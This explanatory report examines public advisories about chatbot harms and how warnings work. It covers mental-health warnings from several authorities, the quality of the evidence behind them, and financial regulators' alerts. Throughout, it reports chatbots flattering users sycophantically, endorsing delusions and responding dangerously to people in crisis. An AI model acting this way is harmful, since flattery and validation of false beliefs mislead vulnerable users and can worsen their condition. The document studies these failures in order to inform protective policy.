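# Public advisories and consumer warnings about harm from AI chatbots

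## What advisories are and how they are meant to work

An AI chatbot is a program that converses fluently by text or voice. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have many uses, from homework to tax questions, while companies design or market companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. The two types overlap in practice because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots and ask them for advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice within the past year.

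As the use of AI chatbots has spread, health authorities, consumer-protection offices and financial regulators have begun to warn the public about them. A public advisory is a statement by an authority or professional body that tells people about a risk and what to do about it. It is not binding, but it may put some pressure on companies and lawmakers. Otherwise it works only if people hear about it and change what they do.

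### The harms at issue

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that other relationships suffer, or that the person finds it hard to stop. One suspected contributor is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which sycophantic chatbots left people less willing to repair a quarrel and less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Users still tended to prefer these chatbots to ones that pushed back.

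Sycophancy is also relevant to reinforced delusions, popularly called "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot confirms and elaborates a false belief, such as that the user is under surveillance. Poor responses to suicidal users range from missing the signs of a crisis to supplying dangerous information. Zhou and colleagues note that people have linked chatbots to cases of suicide, though such links don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

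Chatbots can also cause financial harm in two ways. A chatbot may give wrong financial advice, for example on a pension transfer. A user who follows it may have nobody to claim compensation from, whereas a licensed adviser's client can often complain to a regulator or an ombudsman. Criminals also use chatbots to defraud people by writing convincing messages, keeping up a false romance with many victims at once, or posing as an investment service.

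### Four instruments and a hybrid

Authorities and companies have four tools against these harms, which differ mainly in who has to act before anyone is safer. The public advisory is the least binding. For example, a health department might post a notice recommending that parents ask which chatbots their children use and what for.

A voluntary on-product warning is one that a company chooses to show on or inside its product, such as the line "AI can make mistakes", which ChatGPT and Gemini display in some form near the chat window. Other warnings are required by law, such as the health warnings on cigarette packets. Andrews (2011) draws the same distinction in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter of a US Food and Drug Administration guide to risk communication. Some requirements cover a whole industry, while others depend on what a company claims. For example, a food maker that mentions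 cholesterol must also state the saturated fat content.

A product-level mandate goes further and requires the company to build, limit or run the product in a certain way. For example, a New York Senate bill from the 2025–2026 session would prohibit AI companies from using features considered unsafe for minors. Part of the case for such mandates is that warnings cannot compensate for flaws in a product's design, which Andrews concedes despite generally favouring warnings.

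A required disclosure reminder does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is a notice, often repeated, that the user is talking to an AI and not a person. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this sort of disclosure as the focus of recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI. The reminder is a legal mandate and resembles a product rule, since the company must provide it and a regulator can check whether it has. But the chatbot itself behaves exactly as it did before, so whether the reminder protects users depends on how they respond, as with any other warning. A company can comply fully even if no user reads the reminder, or if every user reads it and carries on, having already known that the chatbot was a machine.

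Who controls the product also matters. A fraudster won't put an honest banner on a fake investment chatbot, so an advisory may be the only one of the four that is addressed to the victim of that kind of fraud. Rules for the general-purpose chatbots that criminals use are a separate defence.

### The steps a warning must pass

To prevent harm, a warning must reach the person at risk, who must then notice it, understand it, believe it, feel that it applies to them, be able to act on it, and keep up the new behaviour. Lists of this kind go back to the psychologist William McGuire. Andrews gives eight steps, while Rice and Atkin (2009), in *Public Communication Campaigns*, give thirteen, the last of which is encouraging other people to do the same. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), who surveyed research on workplace warnings, point out that any stage can be a bottleneck that stops the process.

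It is often hard to get a warning to the people who need it. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives the example of a tornado that threatened Saragosa, Texas. An English-language radio station broadcast the warning, but the residents routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old is unlikely to see an advisory on a ministry's website, but may hear about it from a parent or a doctor who follows the news. A banner above the chat window is much more likely to reach users because it is in front of all of them.

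Size and contrast help people notice a warning, but they pay less attention to it after repeated exposure, particularly when no harm follows straight away, and most conversations with a chatbot end without any obvious harm. In the research on disclosures that Andrews reviews, people understood specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor", and short disclosures, of ten words or fewer, better than long ones. These two aims can conflict. "AI can make mistakes" is short, but it doesn't specify which mistakes or how serious they are.

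The people with the most at stake may be less likely to believe a warning. Frequent drinkers are likely to know about the warnings on alcohol, but according to Andrews they find them less believable than occasional drinkers and non-drinkers do. Heavy users of chatbots could well react in the same way, though that is an extrapolation from alcohol warnings.

The Health Belief Model mainly concerns the fifth step, whether the person feels that the warning applies to them. Social psychologists at the US Public Health Service developed it in the 1950s to explain why people do or do not take precautions. In this model, people judge how susceptible they are to a danger and how severe it would be, and weigh the benefits of a precaution against the barriers to taking it. Later versions add people's confidence in their ability to act, and a cue that prompts the decision, such as a remark from a doctor.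 So someone may accept that chatbots can foster dependence and that dependence is serious, but still do nothing because they think their own risk is close to zero.

The third-person effect is the tendency to think that media messages sway other people more than oneself. Ibrahim and colleagues offer it as one possible reason why a generic warning about sycophancy might fail, since readers can accept that flattery works on people in general but doubt that it works on them. Flattery is also harder to warn about than false news. A reader can discount a false claim about the outside world, but a sycophantic answer concerns the user's own conduct and comes with the pleasant feeling of having been right.

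People who feel at risk also need something they can do about it. Kim Witte, a communication scholar, built the Extended Parallel Process Model around this need, partly to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) sets out the model, in which people's responses depend on perceived threat and perceived efficacy. Perceived threat combines how severe they think the harm is with how susceptible they feel to it. Perceived efficacy combines the belief that the recommended action works with the belief that they can carry it out. People who perceive little threat ignore the message. Those who perceive a serious threat and feel able to meet it try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. Those who see no way to reduce the threat control their fear instead, through denial or emotional distance. ORAU's *Extended Parallel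 Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from a US university consortium, cautions that messages that leave people in this position can backfire. According to Rice and Atkin, threat determines how strongly people respond, while efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every night would feel more threatened after reading a notice that such chatbots can deepen isolation. If the notice contains nothing else, the quickest way for him to feel better is to decide that it concerns other people. Efficacy information is the part of a warning that tells people what they can do instead and that it will work. Here, it would give him the number of a helpline or the address of a local group, with some reason to think that calling or going would help. Lindell and Perry draw on a theory in which attitudes towards a protective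 act predict behaviour better than attitudes towards the hazard, so his opinion of the group may matter more than his opinion of the chatbot.

Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that covered 127 papers and found that fear-based messages were effective in general and more effective when they came with efficacy information. This is a good reason to include efficacy information, but it gives much less support to the other half of Witte's model, the idea that a frightening message without such information will usually backfire.

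Campaigns often fail at the last step, which is sustaining the change. Valente and Schuster conclude in *The Public Health Perspective for Communicating Environmental Issues* that the media can powerfully shift attitudes and beliefs but typically do not shift behaviour, because changing often means giving up something rewarding for something less so. Where behaviour does change, the effect is often brief. A companion chatbot is rewarding in this sense because it is available at any hour and always responds patiently.

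The sequence is a simplification. As Lindell and Perry say of their own model, few people go through every step in order. A source with enough credibility or power can get people to evacuate without explaining why. Children brush their teeth because their parents make them, and learn the reasons later. In *From awareness to behaviour*, Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) tested a version of the sequence on Make Healthy Normal, an Australian campaign about overweight, by surveying the same adults three times over twelve months. For most steps, people who had completed one were more likely to have completed the next, from recognising the advertisements to trying to exercise more or eat less fast food. But some links skipped steps. People's confidence in their ability to change was linked to trying to change directly, as well as through a stated intention.

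An evaluation of the same campaign's first phase found that it raised knowledge but had no effect on behaviour. So the steps can describe quite well which people change, even when the campaign itself has changed hardly anyone.

### A worked example

The table uses invented figures to show how the number of people remaining falls over a chain of this length. Suppose 1,000 people use chatbots in a way that puts them at risk, and a health authority publishes an advisory. Each percentage is the share of people remaining after the previous step who pass the current one. The last two columns give lower rates for a highest-risk group of 200.

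| Step | Pass rate | Left of 1,000 | Pass rate, highest risk | Left of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the person | 50% | 500 | 40% | 80 |
| Noticed | 60% | 300 | 48% | 38 |
| Understood | 80% | 240 | 64% | 25 |
| Believed | 75% | 180 | 60% | 15 |
| Felt to apply to oneself | 50% | 90 | 40% | 6 |
| Can be acted on | 40% | 36 | 32% | 2 |
| Kept up | 50% | 18 | 40% | under 1 |

If people pass each step at the ordinary rates, 18 in 1,000 make a lasting change, even though the average pass rate per step is 58%. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. A warning that reached everybody would raise the number from 18 to 36, and practical help that raised the sixth rate from 40% to 80% would do the same. Even 18 in 1,000 is not negligible for something as cheap as a published notice, since it amounts to 18,000 people in a million at risk.

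Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 are at much higher risk than the rest, perhaps because they are isolated, unwell or already dependent, and that they pass each step only four-fifths as often. This modest gap compounds over seven steps, leaving them about 21% as likely as the others to pass all seven (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21), so fewer than one of the 200 makes a lasting change. About 14 of the other 800 still do, so the total falls only from 18 to 15.

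The amount of harm prevented falls much further. Suppose that without the advisory 20 of the 200 and 10 of the 800 would come to serious harm, and that a lasting change in behaviour always prevents that harm. In a population of a million, there would be 30,000 cases without the advisory. It would prevent 540 of them if everyone passed at the ordinary rates, but only about 256 with the lower rates in the highest-risk group. A survey that counted only how many people had changed their behaviour would show little of this difference.

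People at highest risk may be less likely to pass some steps but not others. Alcohol research suggests they pass less often. Frequent drinkers doubt the warnings, and Andrews reports that the small decline in drinking during pregnancy six months after the labels appeared was among lighter drinkers. But Zhou and colleagues found that information about the risks of chatbots lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI.

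Real campaigns show similar losses. *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®* (Davies, Pescud and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a four-week, just under 200,000 Australian dollar advertising campaign in Western Australia that encouraged people to spend two hours a week on music, reading, dancing or another art they enjoyed. Of 661 people surveyed, 157 had come across the message, 77 of those understood it, 75 of those agreed with it, and 54 of those intended to act on it. Those 54 people were 8% of the sample, even though following the advice did not require giving anything up. Established health campaigns in the state, with television advertising, average 16% on the same measure. The study did not measure behaviour.

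The survey also produced a much higher figure. After the researchers explained the message to all 661 respondents, 42% said that knowing about it made them think of doing something. But by explaining it, the researchers had already taken everyone past the first steps. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, on a US campaign to get young people moving, concludes from McGuire's work that planners who expect to lose people at each stage should start with as large an audience as they can.

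### How researchers measure the effect of a warning

Some of the people who change after a warning would have changed without it. The best way to account for them is a randomised experiment, in which chance alone decides who sees the warning. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference between them comes from either the warning or luck. In one such experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, under one of three warning banners or none. They preregistered the experiment by recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it hard to run many comparisons and then report whichever one came out well.

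Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who read detailed cards about the risks of chatbots rated their trust in them for health information at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only "AI can make mistakes". The standard deviation was about 0.9, so the gap of 0.40 is a little under half a standard deviation. The researchers report d = −0.45, where the minus sign means lower trust. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th, and an effect of 0.5 moves them to the 69th. Effect size doesn't measure how much the outcome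 matters, so a medium effect on trust could matter less than a small effect on whether someone in crisis calls for help.

Chance pushes every estimate somewhat up or down, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they don't show that there is none. Ibrahim and colleagues declared in advance that the smallest effect of interest to them was 0.15. For their most explicit banner, the interval for people's intention to repair the conflict ran from −0.12 to +0.09, which excludes an improvement of that size. For people's belief that they were in the right, which the banner should have lowered, the interval ran from −0.20 to +0.02. That range includes both zero and a reduction of 0.15, so the experiment doesn't show whether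 the banner lowered this belief by a worthwhile amount.

Researchers can seldom randomly assign who receives a government advisory, so they mostly study real advisories through natural experiments. These estimate an effect by using an event outside the researchers' control, such as the date of an advisory. Researchers compare behaviour before and after the event, if possible alongside a group that the event did not affect. Other changes at about the same time can bias the estimate. For example, an advisory may follow a run of alarming news stories that may have changed behaviour on their own.

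The Stanford Heart Disease Prevention Program, a planned campaign, shows how much a comparison group can change the estimate of a campaign's effect. Behaviour improved in the communities that received the campaign, but the comparison communities quickly caught up, and Valente and Schuster report that the programme is credited with only a modest change.

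## Official warnings about psychological harm

Several authorities have warned about chatbots and mental health since early 2025, and some of the first warnings were for parents. In February 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published an advisory on companion chatbots for parents, carers and educators. It lists risks including dangerous advice about self-harm and eating disorders, dependency, sexualised conversations and overspending on premium features. It advises parents to ask children what they do online, set limits with parental controls, and help them notice when loneliness, boredom or stress leads them to use a chatbot. For children who already use companion chatbots heavily, it recommends cutting down gradually and suggests replacements such as hobbies, in-person friendships, breathing exercises and counselling services. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said in eSafety's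 *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* that the burden must not fall solely on parents and individuals. eSafety has since also used legal notices and industry codes.

On 21 May 2025 Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, issued a much shorter alert, *Social AI Chatbots Pose serious risks for children*. It advises parents to talk to their children about chatbots, teach them that the characters are not human, monitor their use and respect age restrictions. It also says that anyone who believes a company is breaking the law can file a complaint. It does not list a helpline or signs of trouble, or suggest what a lonely child might do instead. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser alerts parents to dangers of social AI chatbots* (2025), Weiser said he issued the alert because of a sharp rise in reports of children taking risks, including self-harm, as a result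 of these chatbots, but he gave no number or source.

A year later, on 20 May 2026, the office of the US Surgeon General, part of the federal health department (HHS), published *Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (HHS, 2026). The post of Surgeon General was vacant at the time, according to The Star's *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time* (2026). The advisory has only a few lines on chatbots. The office counts them as part of the "digital ecosystem", names companion AI as an emerging concern that brings new risks to mental and physical well-being, and asks policymakers to investigate. Its one citation for those risks is a news article in the medical journal *JAMA*.

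Families get general advice about screens, such as keeping devices out of bedrooms overnight and limiting 6- to 18-year-olds to two hours a day. None of this advice is specific to chatbots, and a time limit is poorly suited to chatbots because a child could have a dangerous conversation about self-harm in ten minutes. The HHS press release doesn't mention chatbots.

### Warnings to users

Other authorities have addressed users directly. In September 2025 Claire Murdoch, NHS England's national mental health director, said that people should not rely on chatbots for mental health advice or let them replace registered therapists, and should use only digital tools "proven to be clinically safe and effective" (Watling, *NHS urges young people not to use ‘harmful’ AI chatbots as therapist*, 2025).

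Shortly before Christmas, Adrian James, the national medical director for mental health, said in The Independent's *Officials warn against using AI chatbots when seeking mental health support* that AI was a fantastic resource when people used it appropriately. He worried most about users at risk of losing touch with reality, because chatbots tend to agree with them and are not sophisticated enough to notice and challenge problematic thoughts. He told people to phone 111 in a crisis, and to refer themselves to NHS talking therapies or see a GP about depression or anxiety.

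The most detailed warning is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025), produced with the help of 15 expert advisers. It makes eight recommendations, each with separate advice for groups such as users, parents, clinicians, developers, researchers and policymakers. The first is not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, though the advisory accepts that they may be suitable as a supplement to ongoing professional care. It advises users to tell their clinicians which tools they use, be extremely cautious about sharing sensitive information, and watch for signs of over-reliance, such as hiding their use or preferring the chatbot to people. It advises parents to look out for changes in sleep, social withdrawal and mentions of an AI friend.

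In 2026 the American Psychological Association added a guide to using AI advice safely, summarised in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. The guide suggests checking mental health information with a practitioner, asking the chatbot for strategies from research-backed therapies, telling it to challenge one's thinking, and not letting its use cut into sleep, work or time with other people.

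In *Use of AI Chatbots for Counselling and Mental Health Support* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, Singapore's Ministry of Health considers chatbots generally inappropriate as a replacement for a qualified provider. It reasons that people choose chatbots because they are anonymous and available at any hour, so it points to services meant to have the same advantages, including the 1771 helpline and the website mindline.sg.

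The World Health Organization's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (March 2026), written for governments and industry, reports on a WHO-supported workshop of more than 30 experts. The experts recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. They wanted the response to cover all generative AI products, including those with no mental health purpose. Their recommendations carry less weight than formal WHO guidance would.

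| Issuer and date | Addressed to | Request | Alternative offered | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, February 2025 | Parents, carers, educators | Supervise: talk, set limits, reduce use gradually | Hobbies, friends, counselling services | Recent reports, one suicide |
| Colorado Attorney General, May 2025 | Parents | Supervise: talk, monitor, use parental controls | None | A rise in reports, without figures |
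| NHS England (Murdoch), September 2025 | Patients, especially the young | Do not use it as a therapist | Registered therapists, clinically proven digital tools | "Alarming reports" |
| American Psychological Association, November 2025 | Public, clinicians, developers, researchers, policymakers | Do not rely on it for treatment; otherwise use it with care | A qualified professional | Published research, documented cases |
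| NHS England (James), December 2025 | Anyone seeking mental health support | Do not rely on it for that support | 111, talking therapies, GP | His experience as a psychiatrist |
| Singapore Ministry of Health, February 2026 | Parliament | Do not use it to replace qualified care | Helpline, website, outreach teams | None |
| HHS, May 2026 | Young people, families, schools, others | Supervise: delay and limit screen use in general | 988 crisis line, offline activities | One news article on chatbots |
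| American Psychological Association guide, 2026 | Users | Use it with care: verify, ask for challenge, limit time | A practitioner to check the advice | Guidance from an expert panel |

Organizations that issue warnings may advise people not to use a chatbot for a particular purpose, advise them to use it with care, or ask someone other than the user to act, for example by supervising a child. These distinctions tend to disappear when others repeat the warnings. The University of Minnesota's headline, *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*, omits that the APA accepts chatbots as a supplement to therapy.

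### What the evidence can establish

Much of the evidence behind these warnings consists of individual cases. eSafety mentions the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in the United States, and Murdoch mentions reports of dangerous advice. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* says that most of what is known about the risks comes from case reports and media narratives, and that there is still little robust data.

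A case can show that a harm is possible. If a transcript survives, it may show what the chatbot wrote and how the person's ideas changed. A transcript in which a chatbot repeatedly endorses a delusion is strong evidence that the chatbot responded badly, and some evidence that it made the delusion worse. But someone becoming psychotic may also talk to a chatbot more because of the illness, and a reader can't distinguish the two explanations from the transcript alone.

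In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations and internal documents that doctors and journalists seldom see. But a complaint is one side's account, lawyers choose cases they think they can win, and a settlement usually doesn't determine whether the chatbot caused the harm.

Cases are even less useful for estimating how often chatbots cause harm. Suppose that ten million adults use a chatbot and that people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. About 1,000 of the users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would leave behind conversations about their distress. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 50 more deaths a year, but nobody could detect that increase by collecting cases. Any deaths it prevented would be even harder to find because there would be no case to report.

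Complaint systems have a similar weakness, because complaints can rise with more harm, more users or more publicity, including publicity from an official warning. Pennsylvania's governor launched a complaint system for chatbots in February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The same weakness affects the rise in reports that prompted Weiser's alert. It also affects the conversations that parents reported publicly and that attorneys general cited in a letter to AI companies, which is on the Iowa Attorney General's website.

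Tests of chatbots give firmer evidence about how they respond. Typically a researcher or another AI plays a user in distress, and clinicians judge the replies. The Dutch data protection authority warned the public in February 2025 after analysing nine popular companion and therapy apps. According to Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025), the authority found that the apps responded inappropriately and sometimes dangerously to users who talked about their mental problems, and rarely told users in crisis to seek professional help. The authority did not name the apps, as IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025) notes, so users could not tell whether theirs was among them.

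Researchers audited 810 chatbot conversations and found that the chatbots frequently amplified psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026).

When testers write the user's side of a conversation, they can change one detail at a time and see how it affects the reply, so this is the best available method for finding out why a chatbot responds badly. Such tests can't show that a reply hurt anyone, because no real user was at risk, and they don't measure how often chatbots reply badly in ordinary use. If a chatbot mishandles 30% of scripted crises, the number of people affected depends on how many write anything like the scripts. The results also go out of date quickly because companies often replace their models. An analysis from early 2025 is of little use for judging the chatbots that people use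 now.

Surveys of clinicians provide secondhand evidence about real patients. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 US psychologists and found that 97% thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, while 15% said their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Only the second figure describes what psychologists think they have seen, and it is a share of psychologists, not of patients. If each psychologist saw 50 patients a year, and each of the 15% had one such patient, 15 in every 5,000 patients, or 0.3%, would be affected.

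Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with worrying cases may have been more willing to respond. Psychologists also see few of the people who use a chatbot in place of therapy, and they have a professional stake in how chatbots compare with therapy. The respondents also reported good effects. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said patients used the chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 68% said patients felt supported or validated. The 68% figure is hard to interpret because a sycophantic chatbot would also make people feel validated.

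A smaller British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners mostly measured concern. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports that 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight and 87% about inaccurate information. Practitioners could reasonably have these concerns whether harm was common or rare.

The issuers draw on overlapping research and sometimes on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Caroline Figueroa, for instance, advised on the American Psychological Association's advisory and took part in the workshop that WHO supported.

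There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to vulnerable people, and it is plausible that this has made some of them worse. But the rate of harm is unknown, so authorities can't tell readers how likely they are to be harmed. This makes it difficult to persuade readers that a warning applies to them.

### Whether people can act on the warnings

Many people may not realise that the warning "Do not use a chatbot as a therapist" applies to them. The American Psychological Association counts asking for another perspective, relationship advice or ways to improve one's mood as emotional support, which it describes as one of the most common uses of chatbots. Someone who tells a chatbot about a break-up probably doesn't think of it as therapy. The association's later guide is easier to follow because it suggests asking a chatbot to challenge one's thinking, which anyone can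 do. This may not be enough, however. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that reducing sycophancy takes changes by companies as well as custom settings or prompts from users.

The advice to parents varies just as much. The Colorado alert's advice, "Be active in their online activities", is vague. Parents can more easily act on the American Psychological Association's list of warning signs or eSafety's suggestion to find out which moods lead a child to the app.

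The alternatives are least useful to people who cannot get care. James's advice to phone 111 is useful immediately, but a referral for talking therapy may lead to the same wait that sent the person to a chatbot. In a November 2025 poll by the charity Mental Health UK, which The Independent reported alongside his warning, almost a quarter of those who had used chatbots for their well-being cited long NHS waits as a reason.

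The American Psychological Association's advisory has the same problem. It begins by describing how a shortage of providers and gaps in insurance push people towards chatbots, then recommends chatbots only as a supplement to care that those people don't have. Near the end, it lists whether AI tools can safely support patients on long waiting lists as a question for researchers. It advises developers to display the 988 crisis line in their apps, but doesn't mention the line in its advice to users. It also says that some wellness tools without AI seem to be safe and beneficial. People on a waiting list might be able to try these, but the advisory doesn't present them as a substitute for a chatbot.

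Murdoch's advice to use only clinically proven digital tools also depends on where the reader lives. GAO reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026. Singapore's ministry comes closest to solving the problem, since it started from what people like about chatbots and looked for human services with the same qualities. But the ministry says it needs to make these services better known.

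Warnings often address someone other than the person at risk. Advice to parents makes sense for young children, who can't judge the danger and whose parents control their devices. It works less well for teenagers with something to hide. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who worked on the American Psychological Association's advisory, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. He said they were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). A teenager in an unsafe home may be talking to a chatbot because of a parent. The Surgeon General's office directly tells young people to call or text 988 in a crisis, but doesn't connect this advice with chatbots.

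James addressed the warning to users, but people with psychosis often don't believe they are ill, and a chatbot that agrees with them gives them another reason not to. A relative or friend may be the only person who can act on the warning, and would need to know what to look for and whom to call.

### Whether to warn before the evidence is in

The Surgeon General's office justifies its advisory with the precautionary principle, under which "action cannot wait until all evidence is available". The argument has some force for chatbots because the possible harms include suicide, which is irreversible. By the time a study has followed users for several years, companies will have replaced the chatbots they used, so an authority that waits for conclusive evidence may never have any about current products. A notice is also cheap to publish and easy to revise. Doctors already act on case reports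 of suspected side effects from medicines before anyone has measured how common those effects are.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm a warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the good the warning would destroy if it isn't. Warning is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is ten times *C*, an authority should warn once it thinks the probability of real danger is above about 9%. If *B* and *C* are equal, it should wait until the danger is more likely than not. The case for warning early therefore depends heavily on *C* being small relative to *B*.

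Critics of blanket warnings can reply that *C* may be large. Mental health care is scarce, expensive or stigmatised in much of the world (World Economic Forum, 2026). The American Psychological Association notes that chatbots may be the only private or psychologically safe outlet for some young people and other vulnerable groups. If a warning persuades them to stop using chatbots, they may have no support. Warnings may also lead cautious users with little at stake to stop while dependent users continue. Users who have heard that they shouldn't use chatbots for support may also become less willing to tell a clinician that they do, although the association wants patients to disclose it.

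The benefits people might lose by avoiding chatbots are also uncertain. The studies that the association cites link chatbots and apps designed for mental health to lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, but it says that high-quality, large-scale trials are lacking. It considers the research on general-purpose chatbots too weak for strong conclusions. It also calls for research on how chatbots affect people's willingness to seek care. Discouraging chatbot use would do good if chatbots mostly replace doctor's visits, but harm if they often prompt people to make an appointment.

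This uncertainty matters much more for some warnings than for others. Modest evidence is enough to justify telling people to phone 111 in a crisis instead of relying on a chatbot, because almost nobody loses anything by following that advice, even if most chatbots handle most crises well. The same is true of telling relatives what to do when someone's beliefs become strange after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot. People with no other support would give up far more if they followed advice to stop using chatbots for their mental health, so an authority that gives this advice needs either better evidence of harm or an alternative to offer.

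## Official warnings about financial harm

Financial regulators warn about three dangers involving AI. A general-purpose chatbot may give wrong advice about money, so users need to check its answers. A company may exaggerate how well its AI trading tool predicts prices, so buyers need to check the seller. Criminals may use chatbots, cloned voices and fake video to steal even from people who have never used a chatbot, so targets need to check who is contacting them.

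### Wrong advice from general-purpose chatbots

In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, published a warning to investors. Italy's regulator, CONSOB, hosts a copy titled *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing*. ESMA warns that public AI tools can give convincing, professional-sounding advice, and may ask about a user's finances and goals, which can make the advice seem tailored. But these tools have no obligation to act in the user's best interest, and their information may be outdated or incomplete. ESMA advises people not to rely solely on them, and to consider consulting an authorised professional about decisions that could affect their financial well-being.

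ESMA also tells people not to share personal data, including their age, marital status and financial situation, because the tools may not be secure. ESMA doesn't discuss the drawback that good financial advice often depends on these details, so a user who withholds them will get a more generic and possibly worse answer.

In August 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published five tips in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. The FCA tells investors to make the final decision themselves, ask the AI for its sources and verify them, know that there is "no safety net" if a general-purpose chatbot's tip goes wrong, remember that past performance is not a guide to future returns, and think long term. The tip about sources is the easiest to follow. The safety-net warning is the most informative, since many of the young investors the FCA surveyed wrongly expected compensation.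 The other three would apply equally to investment tips from people.

The tip about making the final decision also assumes that the AI only answers questions. In *The Mills Review*, a report to the FCA's board on AI in retail finance, Mills (2026) notes that the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let US customers connect AI agents that trade for them within set criteria. For these customers, the important decision is how much money the agent may use, and they make it before any particular trade.

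Neither regulator offers much of an alternative to people who can't afford an adviser. ESMA recommends authorised professionals, but according to Mills only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. The FCA refers readers to its InvestSmart website, which is free but can't provide advice about their own pensions. Mills recommends a public-interest financial service that uses AI, which could eventually give regulators a better option to include in such warnings.

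### Trading tools and fraud

ESMA has separate advice about websites and apps that sell AI-generated "stock signals", often for high monthly or yearly fees. It tells investors to distrust any claim to predict prices with high accuracy. Such claims are also doubtful because someone who could reliably predict prices would usually earn more by trading on the predictions than by selling them.

US regulators issued similar warnings in January 2024. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, warned that AI can't predict sudden market changes and that fraudsters were promising huge returns from trading bots. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the state securities regulators' association and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, issued a joint alert about unregistered platforms that claim their AI can't lose. They advised investors to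 check whether the seller is registered. The alert also warned about faked audio and video, and about relying solely on AI-generated information.

The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, warned in March 2023 that criminals could clone a relative's voice from a short recording and stage a fake emergency. It advised people to hang up and call the relative on a number they know. In March 2025, Singapore's police, central bank and cybersecurity agency warned businesses about criminals who impersonate senior executives on video calls to get employees to transfer money.

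Calling back is good advice because it works even for people who can't tell that the voice is fake. This will matter more over time, since Mills expects AI to make fraud cheaper, more persuasive and harder to spot. Advice to listen for an unnatural voice will go out of date as imitations improve.

Customers may have little choice about using their bank's chatbot. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in June 2023 that these chatbots can give inaccurate information and keep customers from reaching a person, and that banks could break the law as a result.

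| Danger | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice from a general-purpose chatbot | FCA warns, but does not regulate the chatbot | ESMA warns | SEC, FINRA and state regulators warn |
| Wrong answer from a financial firm's own chatbot | FCA regulates the firm | National regulators | CFPB for banks and lenders; SEC, FINRA and states for investment firms |
| Exaggerated claims for AI trading tools | FCA, if the tool gives financial advice | ESMA warns; national regulators enforce | SEC, FINRA and states for securities; CFTC for derivatives |
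| Fraud using AI | Police, FCA and banks | National police and regulators | FTC for scams in general; SEC, CFTC and states for investment fraud |

### What people can claim after a loss

Suppose a married woman in England wants to sell shares that have gained £12,000 in value. The UK taxes such gains above an annual allowance, which was £12,300 until April 2023 and has been £3,000 since April 2024. She asks for advice and gets the old figure, along with a recommendation to sell everything in March, so she expects to owe nothing. But £9,000 of the gain is taxable, and at the higher rate of 24% she owes £2,160.

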